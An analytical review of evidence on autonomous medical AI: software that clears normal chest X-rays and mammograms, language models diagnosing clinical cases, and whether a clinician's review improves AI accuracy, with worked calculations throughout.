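Software that clears films therefore needs a higher sensitivity than the radiologists it replaces. In this study, it had no more critical misses than the radiologists' reports once its sensitivity reached 95.4%. At that setting it missed about 57 films, about a quarter of them critical misses. Raising sensitivity from 87.2% to 95.4% cut total misses by nearly two-thirds but critical misses by only about half, so the serious cases were not especially easy to recover.

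RSNA describes two abnormal films that the software missed at some or all settings. A 67-year-old woman had a tumour that looked like a pleural plaque, a usually harmless thickening of the lining around the lung. The radiologist reported it and referred her for a CT scan. The software would have cleared her at the 98.0% setting, but not at 99.0%. A 49-year-old woman had a faint, fresh rib fracture that the software missed at every setting, including 99.9%, and that the original report had also missed.

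### What counts as a normal chest X-ray

There is no standard definition of a normal chest X-ray. Nash and colleagues point out that a normal X-ray for a young, healthy patient may differ from one for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease. After an operation, some changes are expected and others need urgent treatment, so whether a shadow is alarming may depend on the patient.

The Danish researchers called an X-ray completely normal if it had no findings, and unremarkable if its only findings were on a predefined list of harmless ones. Annalise's software can detect 124 kinds of finding, and the company counts 39 of them as unremarkable, though another company could classify them differently. The adapted score used only the other 85.

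An invented example shows how much the definition of "normal" matters. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 films show nothing at all, 200 show only harmless old changes, and 400 show something that needs attention. Suppose also that a program clears 300 of the first group, 100 of the second and 4 of the third.

| Definition of normal | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| No findings at all | 496 of 600 (83%) | 300 of 400 (75%) |
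| No findings that need attention | 396 of 400 (99%) | 400 of 600 (67%) |

The program and the films are the same in both rows. Under the strict definition, the program looks unfit for use because 100 harmless old changes count as misses.

Radiologists' measured accuracy also depends on the definition of normal. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), an earlier study by the same Danish group, counted even chronic changes as abnormal. Radiology reports had a sensitivity of 72.3% in that study and 87.2% in the later one. Part of the difference probably comes from unreported minor changes that counted as misses only in the earlier study, though the patients may also have differed.

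A patient may be ill even when the chest X-ray is truly normal. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan whatever the X-ray shows. A radiologist can recommend the scan after reading the doctor's request, which is not available to software that analyses only the X-ray. This is one of the difficulties with autonomous reports in the UK, where the law still requires a human to sign them.

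### Misses as a share of what?

*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-month trial of another version of Annalise's software at five hospital sites of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The trial was silent, meaning the software's output did not affect anyone's care. The software classed 12,422 of 63,083 films as normal.

A language program sorted the radiologists' reports into normal and abnormal, and experts reviewed the cases where the report and the software disagreed. The published percentages imply that the software called about 750 films normal when the language program classed the report as abnormal. The experts set aside 412 cases as errors by the language program and judged 31 of the others to be clinically significant misses by the software.

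Of the 12,422 films that the software cleared and that could have gone unread, 31 had a significant miss. A patient whose film the software clears therefore has about a 0.25% chance of a significant miss, or 1 in 400. The paper gives a rate of 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, because it divides the 31 misses by all 63,083 films, including the 50,661 that the software classed as abnormal and radiologists would still have read.

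Dividing by all films can also make a poor program look safe. If the software had cleared only 1,000 films and missed a significant finding on 31 of them, the miss rate would still have been 0.05% of all films, but 3% of the films it cleared.

AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes another British evaluation, this one of ChestLink, a program from the Lithuanian company Oxipit that reports only films it classes as normal with high confidence. The researchers compared its output with 82,761 clinical reports, 37,048 of which were normal. ChestLink cleared 9,821 films. It classed 426 films as normal that clinicians had reported as abnormal, and 15 of these misses were clinically significant. The published rate of 0.15% uses the other denominator, the number of cleared films (15 out of 9,821). It is unclear whether the 9,821 include the 426,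 but the rate is about the same either way.

| | Films | Cleared | Significant misses | Share of all films | Share of cleared films |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHS silent trial | 63,083 | 12,422 (20%) | 31 | 0.05% | 0.25% |
| ChestLink evaluation | 82,761 | 9,821 (12%) | 15 | 0.02% | 0.15% |

ChestLink had a lower rate of important misses than the other program when both rates were calculated with the same denominator, although its published rate was three times as high (0.15% versus 0.05%). The lower rate does not make it the better program, because it also cleared a smaller share of films and the two groups of experts may have judged significance differently.

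Both studies compared the software with radiologists' reports, so neither counted abnormalities that the software and the radiologists both missed. There are probably many of these, because careful rereading of Indian and American films found abnormalities on 14% of those that radiologists had reported as normal. A patient with such a film would be no worse off if the software cleared it, since the radiologist would have called it normal too. The 31 and 15 misses therefore estimate the harm that clearing films by software would add, but not how many cleared patients are ill.

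The share of cleared films can mislead if disease is rare. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of software that separates normal from abnormal chest X-rays. In one study, from India, the software cleared 99.8% of about a million films. According to figures the reviewers reconstructed, only 1 in 1,000 cleared films was abnormal. But only about 3,000 of the million films were abnormal, and the software cleared a third of those. A hospital needs to know both how likely a cleared patient is to be ill and what share of ill patients the software clears.

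The review reports that the software in the 11 studies cleared between 15.0% and 99.8% of films, and it attributes much of the variation to whether the films came from hospitals or from screening. The lower end should be 8.5%, because by the review's own counts the software in the earlier Danish study cleared 130 of 1,529 films. The review lists 28.0% of films as cleared in that study, but that figure is the specificity.

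In their review, Vasilev and colleagues use one large Moscow study, whose first author is also Vasilev, as a benchmark for screening. Software in that study cleared 54.8% of 575,549 films from preventive examinations. They list its specificity as 100%, meaning no false alarms. That would require every film the software did not clear, 45% of the total, to be abnormal, yet they cite abnormality rates of 1–20% for chest X-rays. The reconstruction behind the specificity figure probably counted every uncleared film as truly abnormal, in which case the figure does not measure false alarms. Vasilev and colleagues rate the overall certainty of the evidence as low, yet conclude that such systems are ready for clinical practice. The low rating seems better founded, because only two of the 11 studies tested software prospectively.

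### A trial of unread mammograms

Breast screening avoids most of the problems with definitions because it looks for one disease, which a biopsy can usually confirm. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports AITIC, a trial of AI clearance of mammograms in the screening programme of Córdoba, Spain. The trial included 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 who attended screening between March 2022 and January 2024.

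OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a study in which each woman's examination went through two procedures. In the standard one, two radiologists read it without AI. In the AI strategy, the Transpara software first scored it out of 10, and examinations scoring 7 or less counted as normal without a radiologist reading them. Two radiologists read the rest with the software's help.

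Transpara cleared 19,917 examinations and left 11,384 for the radiologists. This cut the number of readings by 63.6%, from 62,602 to 22,768. The saving in time may be smaller, because a suspicious mammogram probably takes longer to read than an obviously normal one. According to the trial's registry entry, which Syfrah (2021) reproduces, the researchers planned to measure workload by multiplying the number of readings by the average time per reading, but the published figure is based only on the number of readings.

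The AI strategy found 228 cancers and standard reading found 198:

| | Standard reading found it | Standard reading missed it |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy found it | 174 | 54 |
| AI strategy missed it | 24 | Unknown |

Of the 24 cancers that only standard reading found, 11 were in examinations cleared without a radiologist, and 13 were in examinations that two radiologists had read with Transpara's help and still passed. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, compares the 54 cancers missed without AI with 11 missed with it. The second figure leaves out the 13 that radiologists missed while using Transpara, which bring the AI strategy's total to 24.

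The AI strategy found 30 more cancers than standard reading overall, and the gain came entirely from the examinations that radiologists read with AI support. In those 11,384 examinations, it found 54 cancers that standard reading had missed and missed 13 that standard reading had found, a net gain of 41. It could not find any cancers in the 19,917 examinations it cleared without a radiologist, and there it missed 11 that standard reading had found.

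The trial's success seems to come mostly from the help that radiologists got with suspicious mammograms, so it does not show that leaving mammograms unread finds more cancer. Clearing normal mammograms may still have helped indirectly by making radiologists more alert, because they had fewer mammograms to read and a larger share of them contained cancer. They found cancer in about 2% of the examinations left to them, compared with 0.6% under standard reading.

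The 11 lost cancers are 5.6% of those that standard reading found, or about one for every 1,800 cleared examinations. Most were subtle, and for 10 of the 11, only one of the two standard readers had noticed anything. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, cite a Norwegian study's estimate that AI triage could reduce human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. The Norwegian study applied the software to 30,724 old examinations, whereas AITIC tested it on women as they came for screening.

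### More recalls

The AI strategy recalled 5.5% of women for further tests, compared with 4.8% under standard reading. In press coverage of the trial, Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* says this result met the noninferiority margin, but OncoDaily says it did not.

The noninferiority margin was a relative difference of 5%, so the recall rate could rise from 4.8% to about 5.04%. It rose by 14.8% in relative terms (confidence interval 9.0% to 20.6%). Even the lower end of that interval exceeds the margin, so OncoDaily is right. The abstract of Elías-Cabot and colleagues also describes the recall rate as "not noninferior".

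The published rates work out to about 1,720 recalls under the AI strategy and 1,500 under standard reading. The AI strategy therefore recalled about 220 more women and found 30 more cancers, which is about six additional false alarms for each additional cancer. The ratio is similar under standard reading, where about 13% of recalled women had cancer. A programme that accepts its present recalls could reasonably accept these as well, if the additional cancers are as important to find as those it already detects.

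The extra cancers found with AI may be less important on average. The AI strategy found 10.1% more invasive cancers and 35% more cancers in situ, which have not yet spread into surrounding tissue. That works out to about 16 more invasive cancers and 14 more in situ. Cancers in situ were therefore nearly half of the extra cancers, but only about a fifth of those found by standard reading. Some cancers in situ would never have become dangerous, so treating them brings no benefit, but early detection of those that would have become invasive may spare women harsher treatment later.

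Nearly all of the additional cancers found and additional recalls came from ordinary two-dimensional mammograms. About 45% of the women instead had tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a layered image. For them, cancer detection and recall stayed about the same, while the number of readings fell by 65.5%. But nine of the 11 cancers in cleared examinations were among these women, so AI support for the radiologists must have made up for most of those losses. A tomosynthesis service that let AI clear examinations without also giving its radiologists AI support would probably find fewer cancers than it does now.

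Mammograms that no radiologist reads need other safeguards, because nobody will notice a blurred image and ask for a new one. In Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, Elías-Cabot and colleagues call for automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the software before any programme lets AI clear mammograms. ScreenPoint Medical states that its Transpara software is authorised in the US and Europe only as a reading aid. A competing product may have broader authorisation. Blake (2026) reports in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that Vara's software received European certification in September 2026 to report normal screening mammograms without direct review by a radiologist.

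### Cancers that neither strategy found

AITIC cannot show how many cancers both strategies missed. Some of these will be diagnosed before the next screen as interval cancers, which tend to be more serious because they have grown quickly or already cause symptoms. Anyone running a programme that leaves two-thirds of its mammograms unread by a radiologist needs to know whether this will lead to more interval cancers.

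Following the women for longer would not solve this, because AITIC was a paired trial. If Transpara cleared a woman's mammogram but a radiologist in the standard reading saw a tumour, the programme recalled her and doctors treated her. Her cancer could not surface later, as it might have under the AI strategy alone. Only women whom both strategies cleared can develop an interval cancer, so the count is the same for both.

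The researchers could still count how many of those women Transpara had cleared. That would show whether the software had a chance to catch cancers that radiologists missed, but not which strategy leads to fewer interval cancers. According to the registry entry, the study ended on 11 January 2024, the last day of screening.

In the MASAI trial, described in The ASCO Post's *interval cancer rate with ai supported mammography screening*, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 Swedish women to AI-supported or standard screening and counted the interval cancers in each group. But at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial's interval cancer rates do not show whether it is safe to leave mammograms unread by a radiologist.

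## How well do language models diagnose on their own?

Recent language models named the right disease more often than physicians did in most studies that compared the two on written cases. Their lead is less certain than the scores suggest, because a clinician had often written up the case beforehand, or the physicians had to work without their usual tools. Models also help much less when members of the public describe an illness to them. In a randomised trial in Kenya, clinicians supported by a model kept better records, but their patients did not clearly have fewer treatment failures.

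### Diagnosing a whole patient

The programs for retinal photographs and X-rays receive an image and answer a fixed question about it. A doctor who meets a new patient starts with a complaint such as breathlessness, which has dozens of possible causes. The doctor has to decide what to ask, what to examine and which tests to order, and each answer affects what is worth asking next. The result is a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of diseases that could explain the illness.

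Many studies test only the last step of diagnosis, in which the model reads a finished case and lists possible diagnoses. The earlier steps may be harder for it. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which general-purpose models did worse than physicians on cases drawn from real patient data, and worse still when they had to gather the information step by step.

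Sensitivity and specificity don't fit an open list of possible diseases, so researchers usually count how often the list includes the right one, which favors longer lists. On 101 published cases, OpenAI's o1-preview ranked the right disease first 66.3% of the time and in its top ten 81.2% of the time, according to allenlimd's critique *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, which also appeared as an online letter in Science. In a clinic, each extra disease on the list may lead to another test. The cases also nearly always contain a disease to find, so suspecting a rare disease in every tired patient would barely lower a model's score.

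### Seventy-six emergency patients

The letter criticises *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026). The study's most realistic experiment tested OpenAI's o1 on the records of 76 patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. No author lists an affiliation with OpenAI, though one works for Microsoft and another is a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind.

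The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), describes the procedure in more detail. The researchers chose patients at random from a two-week period, including only those later admitted to a medical ward or intensive care. They divided each record into three stages: the nurse's notes at triage, the emergency doctor's notes and test results, and the notes made on admission. At each stage, o1 and two internal medicine physicians listed possible diagnoses from the same text, and the researchers kept at most five from each list. Two other physicians, who had already established the final diagnosis from the complete record, graded the lists without knowing their source. The table shows how many lists contained the exact diagnosis or something very close, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

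| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

At triage, o1 was right about nine more patients than the better physician, but at admission it was right about only two more. The two physicians differed from each other by four to seven patients, so the model's lead could have been noticeably larger or smaller against a different pair.

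In *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, published in You Can Know Things, Kristen Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, points out that neither of the doctors compared with o1 was an emergency physician. She adds that emergency doctors deliberately list diseases that could kill the patient, even unlikely ones, while the study gave credit only for the final diagnosis. A separate experiment in the Science paper tested this skill more directly. On 18 teaching cases, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses at triage, not significantly more than physicians did. The evidence that o1 is better than an emergency doctor at spotting emergencies is therefore weak.

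Hospital staff had also done much of the diagnostic work already. The triage notes included a presumptive diagnosis, and the later notes contained the emergency doctor's reasoning and the admitting team's assessment and plan. The two physicians read the same notes, so o1 had no unfair advantage over them, but a model that starts from another doctor's assessment is giving a second opinion. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, makes a similar point in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. In the same collection, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out that the paper does not analyse which patients the model gets wrong. Its errors could be concentrated among older patients, for example, or those who speak little English.

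The experiment's main strength is that the cases came from private hospital records, which o1 is very unlikely to have seen in training.

A more widely quoted result from the paper, 89% for o1-preview against 34% for physicians, comes from five written cases about what to do next for a patient. The physicians had taken part in an earlier study, where they could use ordinary reference works. Answers mostly gained points for each sensible item and lost none for unnecessary ones, so a long answer could beat a focused one. allenlimd notes that in another of the paper's experiments, graders rated a plan of more than 30 tests "helpful" for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease. The emergency experiment was less vulnerable to this problem because it limited answers to five diagnoses.

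### Consultations with simulated patients

In some studies, the model takes the patient's history itself. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* tested AMIE, Google's system for diagnostic conversations. Trained actors played patients in 159 scenarios from Canada, Britain and India. They consulted AMIE and primary care physicians by text, in random order and without knowing which was which. AMIE's lists of diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians'. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26.

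In this study Google tested its own product, and did so by text, which suits a language model better than it suits doctors, who are used to seeing and hearing their patients. The actors also had scripts, and probably gave clearer accounts than frightened patients would. A later AMIE study, *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), has a fairer design. It uses 100 scenarios that include visible or audible signs. Physicians see the actors by video, while AMIE works by text in one arm and by video in another.

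Nkansah and colleagues compared eight Polish doctors with Doctorina, a consultation system built on OpenAI models. Most of the authors work for A.I. Doctor Medical Assist, a company in Cyprus. Clinicians wrote 150 primary care cases, with common diseases in roughly the same proportions as in Poland's health service records. A language model played each patient, using a list of permitted facts to answer questions. The researchers also tested four general-purpose models, telling them only to pretend to be a doctor and consult a patient.

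| | Most likely diagnosis correct |
|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 66.7% |
| Physicians | 57.0% |

Doctorina's design explains little of its lead over the physicians, since general-purpose models given a one-line instruction also beat them. The test conditions may explain more of it. Each doctor worked through 30 cases in one session of about six hours, or 12 minutes per case, and could not look anything up. The reviewers could see whether an answer came from a doctor or from Doctorina, which may have influenced their judgement. The researchers also chose their main outcome afterwards, because the review had not recorded one of the two they had planned.

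They ran Doctorina four times. They excluded two runs because the development lead had traced them to a different version of the software, and based the main result on whichever of the other two had fewer technical failures. These choices could have favored the product, but Doctorina still beat the physicians by 23.7 points in the other eligible run, compared with 25.0 in the main one. The choice of run made more difference to the comparison with Claude Opus 5, since the two runs agreed in only 85% of cases on whether Doctorina's top diagnosis was right.

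The same OpenAI model, o3, generated both the patient's answers and Doctorina's side of the conversation. A model may work better than a doctor with answers written in the model's own style. This can't explain much of the gap, because Kimi K3 comes from a different developer and did nearly as well.

### Difficult published cases

Since 1923, the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published case conferences in which an expert reasons through a patient's puzzling illness. Developers have tested diagnostic software on these cases for decades. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 of them into an exercise in which the player starts with two or three sentences and has to ask for everything else. A language model with the full case file answers questions and reports test results. If the player orders a test missing from the published case,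 the model makes up a plausible result. Another model judges the final diagnosis, and the software adds up the cost of the tests.

The researchers work for Microsoft and were testing the company's system, MAI-DxO. The system has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One of these doctors looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and another vetoes expensive tests of little value.

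| | Correct diagnosis | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO with o3, highest accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, lower cost | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| Physicians | 20% | $2,963 |

The panel mainly saved money, because o3 alone was already almost as accurate as the cheaper version of MAI-DxO.

The 20% figure is a poor measure of doctors' everyday accuracy. The journal chooses cases because they are unusual, and the physicians were generalists who could not consult colleagues, textbooks or search engines. A generalist with such a patient would normally look things up and call a specialist. The comparison still shows that o3 can draw on knowledge from many specialties at once, which no single doctor can match.

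Microsoft kept the newest 56 of the 304 cases out of development for testing. But the four AI percentages in the table probably cover all 304, including those the developers could use while building MAI-DxO. All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 304 (260 for the highest), while only one does out of 56.

*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) divided 377 published cases into about eight pieces of information each and gave them to the models in a fixed order. After the first piece, o3's list included the right disease in 27% of cases. By the fifth, accuracy had risen by 28 percentage points, which implies about 55%. GPT-4o started at 24% and gained 15 points. The stepwise results compare only these two models, so they don't show how a physician would have done with the same information.

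Case conferences are also carefully edited. They include normal findings, such as a normal scan or the absence of swollen glands, because somebody thought to check for them, and that choice may hint at the diagnosis. When Buckley and colleagues removed the important normal findings, the share of cases in which a model's first choice was right fell by 2–3 percentage points, so these hints seem to help only a little.

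Information that a doctor has already interpreted can matter far more. The same researchers gave Dr. CaBot, their own system, the referral letters of 72 patients whose illnesses earlier doctors had been unable to diagnose. It named the right broad category of disease for 69.4% of them, but for only 38.5% in a set of 26 cases whose letters did not mention the diagnosis. The 69.4% therefore partly measures how well the system recognises a doctor's correct suspicion in the letter. Even 38.5% could be useful to patients who have gone years without a diagnosis, provided someone can check the suggestions.

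Published cases and their solutions may also be in a model's training data. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this with 143 of the journal's cases. o1-preview listed the right disease in 79.8% of those published before its training data ended and in 73.5% of later ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those percentages imply that only 34 cases were published later, so the check could easily miss a true drop of 15 points. Buckley and colleagues also found similar performance on newer cases, which makes a large effect of memorisation less likely.

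The table compares the five studies on these points.

| Test | Who gathered the information | Cases | Physicians for comparison | Cases in training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Hospital staff | 76 random admitted patients | Two internists, from the notes alone | Very unlikely |
| AMIE | AMIE, from actors | 159 scenarios | Primary care physicians, by text | Probably not |
| Doctorina | Doctorina, from a simulated patient | 150 invented cases, mostly common diseases | Eight doctors without references | Very unlikely |
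| MAI-DxO | MAI-DxO, from a model with the file | 304 puzzling published cases | Generalists without references | Possible, less so for the newest |
| o3, step by step | The treating hospital | 377 puzzling published cases | None | Possible |

Only the o1 experiment compared a model with doctors on real patients whose cases did not come from the published literature, and hospital staff had gathered those patients' information. In the comparisons where the AI asked its own questions, the patients were actors or software simulations.

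### When the public consults a model

Panthagani writes that one in three people now turn to AI with health questions. They have no nurse to write up their symptoms first. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested what difference that makes. They gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some participants consulted one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the others used any source they liked.

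When the researchers gave them the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who consulted the same models named one in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than participants who did not use them. The models alone chose the right place to seek help 56.3% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% for the participants using them.

The models had the same medical knowledge in both tests, so the drop of about 60 percentage points came from the conversation. Participants left out important details, and sometimes a model mentioned the right condition but the participant missed it. A score on a complete case description therefore can't predict how well a model will do as the only source of advice for someone at home.

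The three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. AMIE's results suggest that a system designed to take a history can get much more information from a conversation, although the actors playing its patients knew which symptoms they had to report. Like those actors, the participants in the public study were not ill. A real patient knows more about the illness than a short description can convey, but may also be in pain or confused.

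AMIE has since talked to real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), clinicians rated its 98 conversations with patients of a primary care clinic, and on every measure they judged most of them favourably. They found its questions about family history inadequate in four cases and its questions about past illnesses inadequate in two. They considered it acceptable that AMIE left out family history in 43 cases. The patients' ratings were also mostly favourable, though somewhat lower than the clinicians'. These ratings show that patients can hold a reasonable medical conversation with AMIE, but they don't show that it diagnoses correctly.

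### A trial that followed the patients

None of these studies measured whether patients recovered better. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured this in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial at 16 Kenyan clinics run by Penda Health, where three of them work. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors in Kenya, saw the patients and made all the decisions, so the trial tested assistance rather than autonomous diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use a language model inside the electronic record and 51 to use the same record without it. The model checked what the officer had written and gave a red alert if it classified something as wrong or harmful.

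Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the recorded diagnosis appropriate if the officer had the model's help (odds ratio 1.74). The results for the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were similar. But treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without AI (2.0%).

After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, although the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with AI. The two results can point in opposite directions because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic saw 1,088 patients with AI and 401 without, and another saw 90 with and 585 without. If some clinics had sicker patients, the unadjusted rates partly reflect differences between clinics. The adjusted result is the better estimate, but its confidence interval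 runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial does not establish a benefit or rule out a modest one.

The University of Birmingham, which took part in the trial, titled its press release *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The evidence for better decisions comes mainly from the experts' ratings of the records. Officers with AI were not measurably better at prescribing antibiotics or malaria drugs, or at diagnosing and treating high blood pressure. The model commented on what the officers wrote, so some of the improvement may be in their writing rather than their care.

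An improvement in diagnosis can also have little effect on recovery. Suppose that AI corrects the diagnosis of 100 patients in every 1,000, and that treatment changes for 50 of them. If 45 of those 50 would have recovered anyway, and the new treatment works for the other five, then a gain of 10 percentage points in diagnostic accuracy prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients. The effect estimated in the trial was the same size, but the sample of more than 9,000 patients was too small to distinguish it from chance.

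A correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee good treatment. In the Polish study, Doctorina named the right disease in 23 cases where reviewers rated its proposed tests or treatment below "good". In 14 others it got the main diagnosis wrong, yet reviewers rated both its tests and its treatment good or excellent. A model's diagnostic score is therefore a poor basis for estimating how many patients it would help.

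The effect of an autonomous model could be larger or smaller than the effect in Kenya. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts there and found that the officers did not follow the model's advice in 232 and followed it only partly in 573. The experts thought most of the officers' responses were unjustified, so a model acting alone might have helped more patients. But they also rated the model's advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42 of the alerts, and a model acting alone would have had no officer to reject that advice.

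## Does a clinician's review improve an AI diagnosis?

A clinician's review makes AI diagnoses more accurate only if the clinician corrects more errors than they introduce, which becomes harder as the AI improves. In experiments across many fields, people working with AI did better on average than people working alone. But when the AI was more accurate than the people, people and AI together did worse on average than the AI alone. Very few of these experiments followed real patients, so they don't show whether patients would be healthier if AI diagnosed them without review.

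### When review helps

Suppose an AI system is right with probability a. A reviewer corrects a share c of its wrong answers and spoils a share r of its right ones. Then:

accuracy after review = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)c

The first term covers right answers that the reviewer leaves alone, and the second covers wrong answers that the reviewer fixes. Review raises accuracy only if (1 − a)c is larger than ar, which is the same as:

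c / r > a / (1 − a)

The table applies this to 1,000 patients and a reviewer who corrects 40% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 120 | 35 | 78.5% |
| 90% | 40 | 45 | 89.5% |
| 99% | 4 | about 50 | 94.5% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but a more accurate system leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct answers that the reviewer might change to wrong ones. This reviewer's changes raise overall accuracy if the system alone is less than about 89% accurate, and lower it if the system is more accurate than that.

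In the interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), Emanuel, who was lead author on the 2026 JAMA essay, gives the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. A reviewer who corrected 40% of its errors would improve its accuracy only if they wrongly changed fewer than about 1 in 2,500 of its right answers. Present systems such as IDx-DR make far more errors, so reviewers have much more room to improve the systems' accuracy.

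Suppose the reviewer ignores the AI and answers a yes-or-no question alone, with accuracy h. If the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the AI's, then c = h and r = 1 − h. The accuracy after review is then h, so the review helps only if the reviewer is more accurate than the AI. A less accurate reviewer can still help, but only by choosing well which of the AI's answers to change.

Accuracy also weights all errors equally, regardless of the harm they cause. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and that the AI misses 20 of them and raises 80 false alarms. A reviewer dismisses 40 of the false alarms but also 10 of the real cases it found. Accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, but missed cases rise from 20 to 30. The review was worthwhile only if a missed case is less than four times as bad as a false alarm, and few doctors would accept that ratio for cancer.

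### Radiologists reviewing an AI's mammogram readings

Few studies report enough detail to calculate c and r. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) does, for mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and an AI program, Breast-SlimView, marked suspicious areas. Four other radiologists then reviewed the marks and could accept, dismiss or add to them. The researchers randomized whether the reviewer saw marks from the AI or a radiologist, and whether the reviewer knew which. One author works for the program's maker. The table counts readings of single breasts and combines the AI's and the radiologists' first readings.

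| First reading | Number | Changed by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 20 corrected |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | 193 corrected |
| Found a cancer | 316 | 13 spoiled |
| Cleared a healthy breast | 998 | 55 spoiled |

The reviewers corrected 213 of 446 errors (48%) and changed 68 of 1,314 right answers to wrong ones (5%), raising accuracy from 74.7% to 82.9%. If these rates stayed the same, review would lower the accuracy of any first reader who was more than about 90% accurate, because the reviewers would introduce more errors than they corrected.

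Nearly all of the improvement came from dismissing false alarms, which fell by 138 overall. Review added only seven detected cancers, because the reviewers found 20 cancers that the AI had missed but dismissed 13 that it had correctly flagged.

These shares are approximate, because the paper's figures don't fit together. It gives an accuracy of 74.0% for the AI and 84.5% for the radiologists who read first, which should average about 79% and not 74.7%. The separate result for the AI is that review raised its accuracy from 74.0% to 80.8%. (The paper's abstract gives 80.8% as the AI's own accuracy.)

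Review clearly improved the AI's readings, but the reviewed readings were still less accurate than those of an average radiologist working without AI. The researchers had set the program's threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity, which caused many more false alarms. A different threshold might have changed the comparison. The readers also had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and the high share of women with cancer probably made them more alert than they would be in ordinary screening.

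Reviewers dismissed 63% of the AI's false alarms about large calcium deposits, which are usually easy to recognise as harmless, but only 21% of those about benign masses. A more accurate program may make fewer of the obvious errors, in which case *c* would fall as *a* rises.

### Experiments that combine people and AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation.

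| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

One research group used the same experimental design for different tasks and found that human involvement can raise or lower an AI's accuracy. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

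The average loss of 0.23 may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers compared each combination with whichever partner had scored higher, and the higher of two scores tends to include some good luck. But the gap between +0.46 and −0.54 is too large for luck to be the main explanation. A bigger limitation is that most of the experiments weren't medical. At least 20 of the 106 were, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), a summary of the JAMA essay.

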